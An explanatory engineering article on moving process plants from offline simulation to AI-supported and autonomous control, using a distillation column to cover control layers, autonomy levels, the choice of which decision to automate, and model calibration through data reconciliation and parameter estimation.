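# From offline simulation to AI-supported and autonomous control in process plants

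## How process plants are controlled, and where simulation has stood

A process plant makes its products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating fluids or bulk solids. Typical examples are oil refineries, chemical plants and gas plants, most of which run day and night. Operators run the process from a control room. The operating company owns or runs the plant and is responsible for its safety. Engineers have long used computer simulation to design plants and plan their production, while operators made the decisions about the running process. Operators now get real-time advice from models and AI systems, and in a few plants these systems set valves themselves. The size of this change depends on how much of a plant already ran automatically, which is easiest to see on a single piece of equipment.

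### A distillation column and the layers that run it

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. It is a tall vessel with a stack of perforated trays inside, and the feed enters partway up. A heat exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils part of the liquid, usually with steam, and sends vapour up through the trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the light product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column. As the rising vapour meets the falling liquid, the component that boils more easily moves up and the heavier one moves down, so the mixture becomes lighter with each tray up the column. Increasing the steam and reflux makes the products purer, until the column floods, but uses more energy.

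The feed changes in rate and composition, and the weather changes how well the condenser cools, so the flows need constant adjustment. Skogestad (2004), in *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*, counted eleven variables to manipulate in one integrated distillation process. Four of them go to holding liquid levels, which have no effect on running cost at steady state but cannot be left to drift. That leaves seven with which to run the process economically. A whole chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops, and the industry splits the job into layers by speed. Each layer passes down setpoints, the target values that the controllers below it hold. With Skogestad's time scales, and with the safety system added, the layers on a column look roughly like this:

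| Layer | Time scale | What it settles on the column | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | Immediate, when a limit is crossed | Whether to cut off the steam | Engineers, in advance |
| Regulatory control (PID loops) | Seconds | Valve positions | Software; the operator can take over |
| Supervisory control (often MPC) | Minutes | Setpoints for the loops | Software where installed, otherwise the operator |
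| Local optimisation | Hours | Target purities and temperatures | Often engineers and operators, sometimes software |
| Site-wide optimisation | Days | How hard to run each unit | Planners and engineers |
| Scheduling | Weeks | Which feeds to run, which products to make | Planners |

Control of a process plant starts with its sensors and valves. Thermometers measure temperature on selected trays, and other instruments measure pressure, level and flow. Customers pay for the product's composition, but composition is slower and more expensive to measure than temperature, so a tray temperature is often used instead.

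A PID controller connects one measurement to one valve. It computes the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and moves the valve by a sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u = u₀ + K · [ e + (1/τ_I) ∫ e dt + τ_D · de/dt ]

Here u is the signal to the valve and u₀ its resting value. K, τ_I and τ_D are tuning constants that an engineer chooses. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to accumulated error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes how large continuous plants at first had one operator for each valve. The first automatic controllers switched fully on or off, which made the process oscillate. Proportional control stopped the oscillation but left the process slightly off target, and someone had to correct the offset by hand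 until manufacturers added the integral term. Taylor Instrument sold the first general-purpose three-term controller in 1939.

One controller can also provide the setpoint for another, which engineers call cascade control. On a column, the tray-temperature controller commonly sets the steam flow that a second controller maintains by moving the steam valve. If the steam supply pressure drops, the flow controller corrects for it before the tray has time to cool. All the layers above pass setpoints down in the same way.

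The loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that carry out the plant's ordinary control and drive the operators' screens. Operators use those screens to view trends and alarms, change setpoints, or put a loop in manual and position the valve directly.

Single-loop control works poorly where variables interact. In a distillation column, extra steam purifies the bottom product but also pushes heavy material up the column, making the top product less pure. The top controller responds by increasing reflux, which upsets the bottom again. Model predictive control (MPC) handles these variables together. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes how, at each interval, the software uses a model of the process to compute a sequence of future adjustments, sends only the first to the plant, then takes new measurements and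 computes again. The calculation accounts for limits on valves, temperatures and purities.

Steadier control is profitable because it lets a plant run closer to its limits. If a product must be at least 99.0% pure and its purity varies by half a point either way, the safe target is 99.5%. Halving the variation lets the target drop to 99.25%, which takes less steam. An early MPC application of the 1970s worked on the main column of a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The controller held key tray temperatures by adjusting product flows, and Qin and Badgwell give the reported benefit as $150,000 a year, from a larger flow of light product.

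Above MPC comes the question of what the targets should be. Real-time optimisation answers it by minimising a running cost, which Skogestad's 2023 review writes as

J = p_F F − p_P P + p_Q Q

where F is feed, P product, Q energy, and each p the corresponding price. When steam is dear, the best purity target falls towards the specification; when the light product fetches a premium, a purer split may pay. Textbook diagrams always show this layer, but Skogestad observes that industrial plants usually have none, and that people often make the decisions above the regulatory layer by hand. In many plants, then, an AI system that proposes better targets would take over a person's judgement and no existing software at all.

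*Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), notes that running a unit at its own optimum does not necessarily maximise the facility's profit. A column could, for example, make more light product than the next unit can take. Company planners settle such trade-offs weekly, monthly or quarterly, often by linear programming, according to the textbook section *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*. People then pass the plan to the units. Lu, in *From Process Unit to Plantwide Control & Optimization*, a presentation for the control supplier Honeywell, described plantwide production as handled by steady-state planning tools working in open loop, so their results were not sent to the plant automatically.

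Each control layer has to act more slowly than the one below it, or it will react to a column that is still responding to its previous move. If the temperature loop responds to a new setpoint as a first-order system with time constant τ, it completes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the change after time t, which is 63% after one time constant and 98.2% after four. When the upper layer's response time is less than about three times the lower layer's, the two layers start to interact and can resonate. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore a ratio of at least four and preferably ten, so a loop with a time constant of one minute should sit under a layer that responds over four to ten minutes. A controller that replaces one layer has to keep the same spacing, even if its computer can run faster.

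Operators enter setpoints where no supervisory software exists, start up and shut down the column, respond to alarms, and take over when a controller performs poorly. They also have information that no instrument sends to the DCS, such as a note from the previous shift about a sticking valve.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from the DCS and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. If the pressure in the column rises too far, for example, the SIS can shut a valve in the steam line without waiting for the operator or the DCS. Engineers choose the limit and the response in advance. The SIS needs its own sensors because a failed pressure sensor in the control system may be what let the pressure rise, and an SIS that relied on the same sensor would fail too. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control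 and real-time optimization* gives safety its own level, between the measuring equipment and regulatory control. Optimisers, old or new, belong several levels higher.

### Simulation at a distance from the plant

A process simulation is a set of equations for what happens inside the equipment, mostly balances of material and energy. For one component on tray n of the column, counting from the bottom and away from the feed, the balance is

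d(M_n x_n)/dt = L_(n+1) x_(n+1) + V_(n−1) y_(n−1) − L_n x_n − V_n y_n

M is the liquid held on the tray, L is the liquid flow leaving a tray, and V is the vapour flow. x and y are the component's fractions in the liquid and vapour. The right-hand side is what arrives from the trays above and below, minus what leaves.

Steady-state simulation sets the left-hand side to zero. It gives the flows, temperatures and compositions at which the column would settle, which engineers can use to answer design questions such as how many trays the column needs, how large a reboiler, and how much steam for a given purity. It does not show how long the column takes to settle or whether the pressure overshoots before then. Dynamic simulation keeps the left-hand side and calculates how the column changes over time. It needs more information, including vessel volumes, valve sizes and controller tuning, but unlike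 steady-state simulation, it can represent a start-up or a pump failure.

Engineers choose a type of model to suit the decision they are making. For optimisation, Skogestad calls for a nonlinear steady-state model, with dynamics added for batch processes and for plants that often change product grade. For designing the control layers, he calls for a linear dynamic model, and the last step of his procedure is a nonlinear dynamic simulation of the critical parts. Planners use much coarser models that cover a whole site. Training departments connect a dynamic simulation to copies of the control-room screens so that operators can practise handling emergencies they may face once in a career or never.

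How closely such a model must match the plant also depends on its use. Skogestad considers a "generic" model sufficient for deciding which variables to control and which valves to pair with them. Such a model has the right structure, but its parameters may not match the true plant. This is enough because a good control structure is generally insensitive to those parameters. Tuning a controller requires either a model specific to the plant or adjustment on the plant itself. Many offline models are therefore useful even though they would give wrong numbers if connected to a running column.

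Offline simulation has no live connection to the plant, so a wrong answer must get past an engineer before it can affect anything there. For example, a simulation that overstates how well each tray separates the mixture will suggest a column with too few trays. The engineer can compare the design with similar columns, add a margin and send it for review before fabrication starts. These checks sometimes fail, but there is time for them. Operator training is a partial exception. If the simulated column recovers from a mistake more easily than the real one, the operator may bring a bad habit into the control room, and only the instructor is in a position to notice.

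### Four positions for a model

The connection between a model and the plant matters as much as the model's contents. Suppose a program computes the best tray-temperature setpoint for the column, and today's result is two degrees below the current setpoint, to save steam. The same program can occupy any of four positions relative to the plant.

An engineer runs an offline simulation on data she has chosen. She can discard a faulty reading, spend a week on the result and ask a colleague to repeat the run. If the two-degree figure is wrong, the consequence is a poor study, and the engineer who relies on the study is responsible.

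In shadow mode the program receives live measurements and computes its actions on schedule, but nobody applies them. The data now include failed sensors, delayed analyser results and gaps. The program has to finish each calculation within the control interval for the trial to be meaningful, although a late result does no harm. The operator runs the column as before and keeps the same responsibility for it. The danger is that the project team draws a false conclusion, because nobody makes the two-degree change and the column's response to it remains a prediction.

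Advisory mode puts the proposal on a screen, and an operator decides whether to enter it. The program again has less time to run, because the operator needs some minutes to read and judge the proposal, perhaps during an upset with other alarms sounding. A bad measurement can now mislead the operator, and an accepted error causes off-specification product, wasted energy or a move towards a trip. The decision is formally the operator's, but the operating company is still responsible for whether the operator had the time, information and training to refuse. Advisory mode is an old idea. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes computers that gave operators current heat balances, yields and other "operating guides", which the operators used at once to reset the instruments, and calls this a loop "closed in real-time, through the operator".

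In closed-loop operation, the program sends its output to the plant without an operator entering it. No one checks a wrong result before it becomes a setpoint, and the program may repeat the error at every interval. Software has to detect a failed thermometer whose readings an engineer would have removed from the data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The operator now supervises and can return the column to its fallback, the ordinary control or manual operation used when the program is off. Much of the responsibility moves to the people who approved the connection and set its limits. Under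 the agencies' principles, it cannot pass to the software, because humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

In closed-loop control, a program can change setpoints while separate controllers move the valves. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a former process-control engineer recalls paper mills where an IBM 1800 computer worked this way with analog controllers. If the computer stopped, the analog controllers could keep holding their last setpoints, a protection that is lost when a program drives the valves directly.

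The four positions describe the path of one output. They differ from scales of autonomy, such as the 0-to-5 scale that ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm, uses to grade plant operations. A single column can simultaneously have PID loops and MPC in closed loop, a purity optimiser in advisory mode and a design model offline.

### What came before present AI

Computers have controlled process plants in closed loop since the 1950s. According to *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995), the concepts were fairly well established by the early 1950s but could not be applied until computers became smaller and more reliable. *Digital Control Systems in the Process Industries* (Phister, 1957), a supplier's paper, compared the digital control system to an operator who follows very complicated instructions and adjusts the process continuously.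 In 1959, Texaco and the computer maker Ramo-Wooldridge achieved closed-loop control of a polymerisation process at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* credits the system with higher efficiency and lower spending on catalyst.

Shell engineers first applied their version of MPC in 1973. Suppliers surveyed by Qin and Badgwell reported 4,542 MPC applications by about 1999, 1,985 of them in refining (figures reproduced by Rawlings in *MPC*). The suppliers' own counts do not show how many of the controllers were still switched on. According to Skogestad, MPC has spread much more slowly outside refining and petrochemicals than its promoters expected in the 1990s, and simpler combinations of PID loops remain the main tool.

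Live optimisation and automatic action are therefore both established. One new element is the learned policy, a function, often a neural network, that turns measurements directly into actions and gets its parameters from training on plant data or on a simulator. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) places such components inside the existing hierarchy, where they can supply setpoints in place of real-time optimisation or a control law in place of MPC. The layers underneath need not change, but an engineer has to check the new component differently. In an MPC controller, she can examine the model and the limits separately and trace a move to one of them. A learned policy may contain no separate model, only parameters whose combined effect she has to test.

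The other new element is the agent built on a large language model, a program that interprets text and data, decides what to do and starts actions by itself. CISA and its partners sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that numbers plant systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place predictive machine learning typically at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on data exported from the plant. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same inputs may produce different answers, whereas a PID controller with the same settings and history always gives the same valve signal. Language models can also fabricate plausible but false data, so the agencies advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

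## Choosing which decision to hand over, and how far

Before a program can run in advisory mode or closed loop, the operating company has to define the decision the program will make. "Optimise the column" is too vague to build or test, because it covers the reflux, the steam, both product flows and the response to every fault. A usable definition covers one decision and lists the variables the program reads, those it may write, how often and in which operating modes it acts, and who can stop it.

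Controlling the liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column is one example. Suppose the ordinary controller handles feed changes badly, so operators correct the bottom-product flow by hand several times an hour. They want to keep the level between 30% and 70% while changing the flow as gently as possible, because every change disturbs the next unit. A program could read the level, feed rate, steam flow and bottom-product flow, and adjust only the setpoint of the bottom-product flow controller, keeping it within 10% of the value estimated from the feed rate. It would act once a minute, and only in steady running with the feed between 80% and 105% of design. The operator could switch it off from the normal control screen at any time, and it would switch itself off if the level sensor failed.

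The list of inputs shows which sensors have to be reliable and what information the operators have that the program will not receive. The list of outputs limits the damage, because a program that writes only one flow setpoint cannot turn up the steam. The interval determines how long a bad value can remain in place. The operating modes determine which data the project team has to collect and which situations it has to test. The company also has to name who can stop the program, or an operator on the night shift may hesitate to override something that management has just paid for.

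Definitions rarely transfer from one plant to another. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Isaksson, 2019), a conference talk from the control supplier ABB, compares plants with cars. A driver controls little more than speed and lane position, and anyone who can drive one car can drive another. A plant has dozens to hundreds of setpoints, and its operators cannot easily move to a different plant.

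### Six levels of autonomy

The company also has to choose how much of the decision to hand over. *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) proposed six levels of autonomy for the process industry, modelled on the car industry's scale for self-driving. Isaksson, a co-author, had already described in his talk what each level could mean in a control room, marking the details as work in progress.

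At level 0 an operator controls everything by hand, including the column's steam and reflux valves. At level 1 control loops run the column during steady operation and alarms report trouble, but she still handles start-up, shutdown and changes of product grade. At level 2 the system assists with those phases too, and decision-support software helps her correct faults. According to Gamer and Isaksson in *Autonomous systems*, the system can also take control for a limited time when she asks, much as a ship's autopilot does. For example, it might increase the steam along a preset ramp while she watches.

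At level 3, the operator requests a start-up and the system carries it out. The system corrects known deviations, such as weaker cooling on a hot afternoon, and proposes a remedy for unfamiliar faults, which the operator must confirm. A level 4 system has full control in certain situations, such as steady running over the usual range of feeds. In these situations it corrects and avoids faults while the operator supervises. A level 5 system has full control in all situations, and nobody needs to be on site. Gamer and Isaksson called level 5 aspirational.

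The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. Gamer and Isaksson explain that the human remains in active control at all times up to level 2, and is "in a passive role at most" above it. Level 3 therefore requires the automation to monitor its own surroundings. On the column, software would have to recognise flooding or a drifting thermometer without relying on the operator. A company that cannot provide such monitoring has good reason to stay at level 2, even if the program's setpoints are better than the operator's.

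A single autonomy level cannot describe a whole plant. Gamer and colleagues point out that engineering and operations may be at different levels, as may control-room work, field work and planning within operations. In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*, Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz sketch a plant with three units at levels 0, 3 and 5. The level also changes with the operating mode. A column might run at level 4 on a steady feed, start up at level 2, and return to manual operation when an important sensor fails.

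Plant users often add these modes in order of difficulty. *Achieving Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer) presents a maturity model from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of plant users. In the paper's example, a chemical company first adds MPC, which steadies normal running and load changes. It then automates start-up and shutdown with software that recognises which state the plant is in. In the last step, it extends the fallback strategies for failed instruments, such as switching to backup sensors, so that the plant can keep running until a planned shutdown.

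A level also means little unless the scale is named. Ordinary PID loops are at level 1 in Isaksson's scheme and level 2 in ARC Advisory Group's. Automatic start-up is at level 3 for Isaksson and level 4 for Litjens and colleagues. A level does not predict how well people will work with the system, either. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of simulator studies of complex process control, report that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting performance.

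To choose a target level, the process-industry trade fair ACHEMA suggests starting with the functions to automate, their benefits and their prerequisites, because the highest level is not necessarily the most economical. A level is most useful when the company assigns it to one decision in one operating mode.

### What makes a good candidate

Decisions that operators make many times a shift are good candidates. Each repetition saves some work, provides an example to learn from and gives the project team another chance to catch an error. ENEOS Materials picked a distillation column in Japan where two hard-to-regulate valves were burdening the operators, according to its supplier Yokogawa in Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*

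The benefit has to be large enough to measure. Suppose a program should save 2% of the column's steam, and that steam use per tonne varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4%. Comparing n days with the program and n days without it gives a standard error of

4% × √(2/n)

For the expected saving to be twice the standard error, n must be 32, so the comparison takes 64 days. It takes longer if one day's steam use resembles the next, as it usually does. Detecting a saving of 0.5% would take sixteen times as many days, by which time the feed or the equipment may well have changed. The company should therefore record its baseline before the project starts. Borghesan and colleagues add that a marginal gain in profit has to justify the cost of building the system, and they expect that cost to grow exponentially with the complexity of the task.

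Years of stored data may contain little useful information. Isaksson reported that, with one method for finding informative periods, less than 5% of normal operating data was useful for identifying a process model. If a controller has held the steam almost constant for a year, the records cannot show how the column responds to changes in steam. A decision is a good candidate for handing over if its input has moved often and for known reasons, or if engineers can safely move it in a test.

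Slow dynamics leave time to notice and correct a mistake. For the column level, the time until an alarm is

t = A · Δh / (F_in − F_out)

where A is the cross-section of the vessel, Δh the height between the present level and the alarm, and F_in and F_out the liquid flows in and out. With A = 3 m², Δh = 1 m and an inflow of 1 m³ a minute, an outflow set 10% too low gives the operator 30 minutes. An outflow set to zero gives her three. The limit on what the program may write therefore matters as much as the size of the vessel.

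Actions should also be easy to reverse. An operator can return a flow setpoint to its old value within seconds, and the level will follow. Stopping a compressor or diverting a stream is harder to reverse, because restarting may take hours and upset other units. Even a small setpoint change can be irreversible if it sends off-specification product into a full storage tank.

Finally, the plant needs a working fallback. If the ordinary level controller can hold the column safely, though less smoothly, switching off the program only reduces performance somewhat. If it cannot, every software failure causes a plant upset. In that case, engineers should repair or retune the ordinary loop first, which may remove most of the problem the AI was meant to solve.

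The same decision can be easier or harder to hand over depending on the plant around it. Borghesan and colleagues list recycle streams, heat exchange between units, shared steam supplies, small buffer tanks, frequent product changes and variable feedstock among the sources of complexity. They judge that an air separation unit, which splits air into its component gases, could feasibly run unattended, but a pulp and paper mill could not. Adding a buffer tank or spare equipment can make unattended operation feasible, but plants are usually complex because the complexity makes them cheaper or more flexible to run.

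Rare emergencies are poor candidates for automation by nearly every criterion. There are few past emergencies to learn from, and common process simulators have very limited ability to reproduce them. The decisions often involve switching machinery on or off, so a wrong one may be hard to undo. There is some case for automating them, because operators have little time and incomplete information during an emergency. Borghesan and colleagues also cite human error as the cause of most upsets, although they trace most operator errors to organisational or design faults. However, the SIS is better suited to the immediate response. AI may still help an operator diagnose what is happening, but that is a different decision and needs its own definition.

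The table applies the criteria to three decisions, with typical conditions assumed. The crude plan determines which crude oils a refinery buys and processes.

| Criterion | Trimming a column level | Changing the crude plan | Responding to loss of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Many times a shift | Weekly or monthly | Perhaps once in years |
| Measurable benefit | Steadier flow, visible within weeks | Profit margin, blurred by changing prices | Avoided accidents, too rare to count |
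| Data | Plentiful if the flow has varied | Past plans and actual yields | Very little |
| Time to correct an error | Minutes | Days or weeks | Seconds to minutes |
| Reversible? | Yes | Until the company buys the cargo | Often not |
| Fallback | Ordinary level control | The planners' existing method | SIS shutdown |
| Suitable use | Closed loop, after trials | Advice to planners | Diagnosis only; the SIS acts |

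### Better plans without moving valves

The crude plan shows that AI can be worth using on a decision that people still make. In 2026 Saudi Aramco began using Emerson's hybrid models in its refinery planning, as described in Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson*. Hybrid models combine engineering equations with relationships learned from data. Emerson's software runs thousands of simulation cases, calibrated with plant measurements, and uses them to build a nonlinear model fast enough for planning across several refineries and time periods.

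Aramco first applied its models to catalytic reformers, which turn naphtha into high-octane petrol components. The models help planners choose feedstock blends and predict product quality and margins. They are meant to narrow the gap between the plan's assumptions and the refinery's actual output, and an Aramco director said they reduced the manual adjustments engineers had to make. Aramco is now extending them to hydrocrackers, which use hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter products. The models do not operate any valves, so planners have time to question a bad prediction, though a bad crude purchase can still be expensive.

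The companies claim prediction accuracy of up to 98.5% in key units. This figure describes the best result, and it is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a simpler model would be. For example, if a unit's yield always lay between 80% and 84%, a constant guess of 82% would be at least 97.5% accurate by a common measure, because it would never be off by more than 2.5% of the actual yield. A more useful test for planning is whether the new model picks a more profitable crude than the old one, measured against the yields that follow.

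### What companies say they want

Demand for autonomy appears to be high, but the main figures come from Schneider Electric, an automation supplier that sells the technology. It commissioned a survey of 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries across North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf, carried out with the research firms Censuswide and Development Economics. Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, also counts plant managers among the respondents. According to Schneider Electric's *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* (2026), 31.5% called greater autonomy a critical priority for the next five years and 44% for the next ten. Fewer than 5% considered it a low priority.

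The survey is weaker evidence of what plants can already do. Respondents rated their own organisations on ARC's scale, and the average was 3.52 out of 5. Schneider Electric converted this to "70% autonomy", even though the levels are not equal steps. But Schneider Electric's *Middle East Sets the Pace for Autonomous Operations in Energy Sector* (2025), published the previous November, said the global energy sector was typically at level 1 or 2 on the same scale. The company's *Europa riskerar att halka efter i klimatomställningen* reports that 31% of organisations worldwide are fully autonomous. On ARC's definition, those sites might need no human intervention at all. That is hard to reconcile with the finding of Borghesan and colleagues that operators still handle most abnormal events.

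The national results come from small groups, because 400 respondents across 12 countries is an average of about 33 per country. All the British percentages that Automation Magazine reports are multiples of four, as they would be with a sample of 25. If the sample was 25, the 8% of British organisations that called themselves fully autonomous represents two respondents.

The answers about barriers are more useful for choosing a first project. Globally, 34% of respondents named high upfront cost, 30% legacy systems, 27% organisational resistance, 26% cybersecurity and 25% uncertain regulation. Chemical Processing reports that nearly 60% of US executives named upfront cost, while in Britain resistance to change came first, at 40%. A company can spread the cost by choosing a decision that recurs at several sites. Evonik, a German chemical manufacturer working with Siemens, prefers to prove its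 system at a major site comparable to several others it operates. It plans to start new functions in observing or advisory modes, then move them to closed-loop control within defined safety boundaries.

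## Making a design model accurate enough for live decisions

After choosing the decision, the company needs a model that predicts how each possible action would affect the plant. It often already has one from the column's design, but that model rests on assumptions that do not hold in the running plant.

### What the design model leaves out

A design model usually assumes clean equipment. The reboiler transfers heat at a rate

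Q = U · A · ΔT

where U is the heat-transfer coefficient, A the tube area and ΔT the temperature difference between the steam and the boiling liquid. Deposits on the tubes lower U. If U falls by 30%, the same heat needs a temperature difference 43% larger, which the steam supply may be unable to provide. A model that still has the original U will recommend a boiling rate the column cannot reach.

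The model also assumes a particular feed composition. Suppose the designers assumed 50% light component, but today's feed contains 46%. At a feed rate of 100 tonnes an hour, the column receives 4 tonnes an hour less light material than the model assumes. If an optimiser sets the light product draw to include those 4 tonnes, it will pull heavy material into the light product.

The other two assumptions are steady state and perfect measurement. A steady-state model doesn't account for the feed changing again before the column has settled. A design calculation also treats every flow as exact, but flows on the plant are measured by meters, which have errors. Malik and Wicmandy (2026), in *Next-gen digital twins*, attribute errors in well-built refinery models to changing equipment, variable feeds and uneven data quality. They work for KBC, a Yokogawa company that sells simulation software, but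 the causes they list are consistent with the physics.

Suppliers often call the converted model a digital twin. In this field the term should mean an online model that engineers keep matched to one plant or unit. *Digital twins in process engineering* (Peterson, Gosea and colleagues, 2025) found that authors often use the term for any detailed model, and that full implementations often fail. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires plant data to update the model and the model to inform decisions about the plant. Speakers repeatedly told the report's committee that publicity about digital twins outweighed the evidence of success.

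As with offline models, the right amount of detail depends on the use. The program that adjusts the column's bottom level, for example, does not need the composition on every tray. According to the National Academies, the right amount also depends on the available computing power and the acceptable cost.

### Adding dynamics

Some live decisions can be made with a steady-state model. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) explains that optimisers commonly use one when the time between runs is much longer than the plant takes to settle. A program that picks purity targets once a day can therefore ignore how the column moves between steady states, but one that adjusts the steam every minute has to account for that movement.

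To add dynamics, engineers have to restore the accumulation terms and model the existing controllers. If the program writes a temperature setpoint, the PID loops determine how quickly the steam valve responds, so a column with slowly tuned controllers may take an hour to make a change that its equipment could make in twenty minutes. Brucel, Thibault and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, consider dynamic models of whole plants impractical and expensive because of the extra effort and data, which is another reason to define the decision narrowly.

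A dynamic model needs to know where the column is now. Only a few trays have thermometers, but the equations need the composition on all of them. A state estimator fills the gaps by running the model forward one interval and correcting the result:

x̂ = x_pred + L · (y − y_pred)

Here x_pred is the predicted state, y the measurements, y_pred the model's prediction of them, and L a gain. Increasing L makes the estimate rely more on the measurements and less on the model, which reduces the effect of model errors but lets in more sensor noise.

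The calculation also has to finish in time. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) proposes a neural network for a distillation column whose operating conditions are changing, arguing that digital twins built from physical equations are too slow for real-time use. That claim is too broad, because whether a model is fast enough depends on its size and the control interval. A model of one column with an hour to run is much more likely to finish in time than a model of a refinery with a minute.

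### Checking the sensors and closing the balances

Brucel and colleagues divide measurement errors into random and gross errors. Random errors scatter around the true value, so averaging reduces them. Gross errors, such as those from a miscalibrated or fouled sensor, shift the reading in one direction, so averaging does not remove them.

The plant's data archive, called a historian, can also introduce errors. Many historians save space by recording a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount or a maximum time has passed. This step alone removes over 95% of the data, according to Brucel and colleagues, and compression then deletes points that lie close to the trend. These deletions have little effect on monthly averages, but a dynamic model may need the small movements that were lost. Engineers should therefore loosen these settings before collecting data. They should also check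 the times of laboratory results. If a technician takes a sample at nine and enters the result at noon, the archive may pair the composition with the wrong temperatures.

Even with healthy sensors, the flows into and out of a column never quite balance on paper. Data reconciliation adjusts them by the smallest amounts that make them balance, and moves the least reliable readings most:

minimise Σ ((x_i − m_i) / σ_i)²  subject to  A x = 0

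m_i is a measured value, x_i its reconciled value and σ_i the standard deviation of the instrument's random error. Each row of A is one balance. For linear balances the answer is

x̂ = m − V Aᵀ (A V Aᵀ)⁻¹ A m

where V is a diagonal matrix of the variances σ_i². Energy balances multiply flows by temperatures, which makes the problem nonlinear, and software then solves it numerically.

The feed to the column should equal the light product plus the bottom product. Suppose the meters read 100, 41 and 56 tonnes an hour, leaving 3 tonnes an hour unaccounted for. The feed meter has a standard deviation of 2 and the others have 1, so their variances are 4, 1 and 1. Splitting the correction in proportion to variance gives the feed four-sixths of it. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a faulty bottom-product meter that reads 48.

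| Stream (t/h) | σ | Measured | Reconciled | Measured, bad meter | Reconciled, bad meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 2 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Light product | 1 | 41 | 41.5 | 41 | 42.8 |
| Bottom product | 1 | 56 | 56.5 | 48 | 49.8 |

The reconciled flows balance in both cases, but with the bad meter all three are wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) points out that the method assumes there are no systematic errors. Any that exist bias the reconciled values. Software should therefore test whether chance could explain the imbalance before spreading it across the meters. The standard deviation of the imbalance is √(4 + 1 + 1) = 2.45 tonnes, so chance easily explains an imbalance of 3 tonnes (1.2 standard deviations) but not one of 11 tonnes (4.5 standard deviations).

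The test shows that something is wrong but not which meter is faulty. To find the faulty meter, engineers need redundant measurements, such as a second meter on the bottom product or a balance around the next unit. The imbalance may also be real. If the level in the column is rising, some of the missing liquid is inside it, so engineers should either use only steady periods or include the accumulation in the balance.

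### Estimating the parameters

The reconciled data go into the next calculation, which adjusts the model to the plant. A presentation by the Mineral Processing Research Institute at Louisiana State University gives the usual online order: gross error detection and reconciliation, then parameter estimation, then economic optimisation. Parameter estimation is another weighted least-squares problem:

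minimise over θ  Σ ((y_i − f_i(u, θ)) / σ_i)²

f_i is the model's prediction of measurement y_i when the inputs are u, and θ holds the unknown parameters. On the column these could be the reboiler's U and the efficiency of the trays. Some methods solve both problems together. *A nested loop for simultaneous model topology screening, parameters estimation* (2022) adds a reconciliation term to the objective it uses for fitting a separation unit.

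It is tempting to adjust many parameters, because each one improves the fit. But a falling tray efficiency and a heavier feed can change the measured temperatures in nearly the same way, and the data then cannot separate them. The approximate covariance of the estimates shows the problem:

Cov(θ̂) ≈ (Jᵀ W J)⁻¹

J contains the sensitivity of each prediction to each parameter, and W contains the weights 1/σ_i². When two columns of J are almost proportional, the inverse becomes very large, so small measurement errors cause large swings in the estimates of both parameters.

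San Yip and Marlin used this covariance matrix to decide in real time how many parameters to update. The number changes as sensors fail and operating conditions vary. In their case studies, updating additional parameters raised profit when several data sets contained enough variation. Engineers can hold the other parameters constant and check the estimates for impossible results. If the estimate of U rises steadily while the reboiler is getting dirtier, the fit is probably compensating for a bad steam meter.

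### Cause and effect in plant records

Years of data from a well-controlled column can give the wrong sign for the effect of steam. Let y be the tray temperature and u the steam flow, both as deviations from normal, and let d be the effect of everything else, such as the feed:

y = g · u + d

The true effect of steam is g. While the records were accumulating, a controller was cutting the steam whenever the tray grew too hot:

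u = −K · y

Every recorded pair of values therefore lies on the line y = −u/K, whatever the value of g. Suppose one more tonne of steam an hour heats the tray by 2 °C, and the controller cuts steam by 5 tonnes an hour for each degree above target. A regression on the records gives −0.2 °C for each extra tonne an hour, as if steam cooled the tray. Integral action also hides the effect, because it holds the temperature almost constant while the steam flow changes.

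A machine-learning model can predict these records very accurately, since the old pattern continues as long as the old controller runs. The predictions fail when a new program starts adjusting the steam by different rules. A random split into training and test data will not reveal this failure, because both sets come from operation under the old controller.

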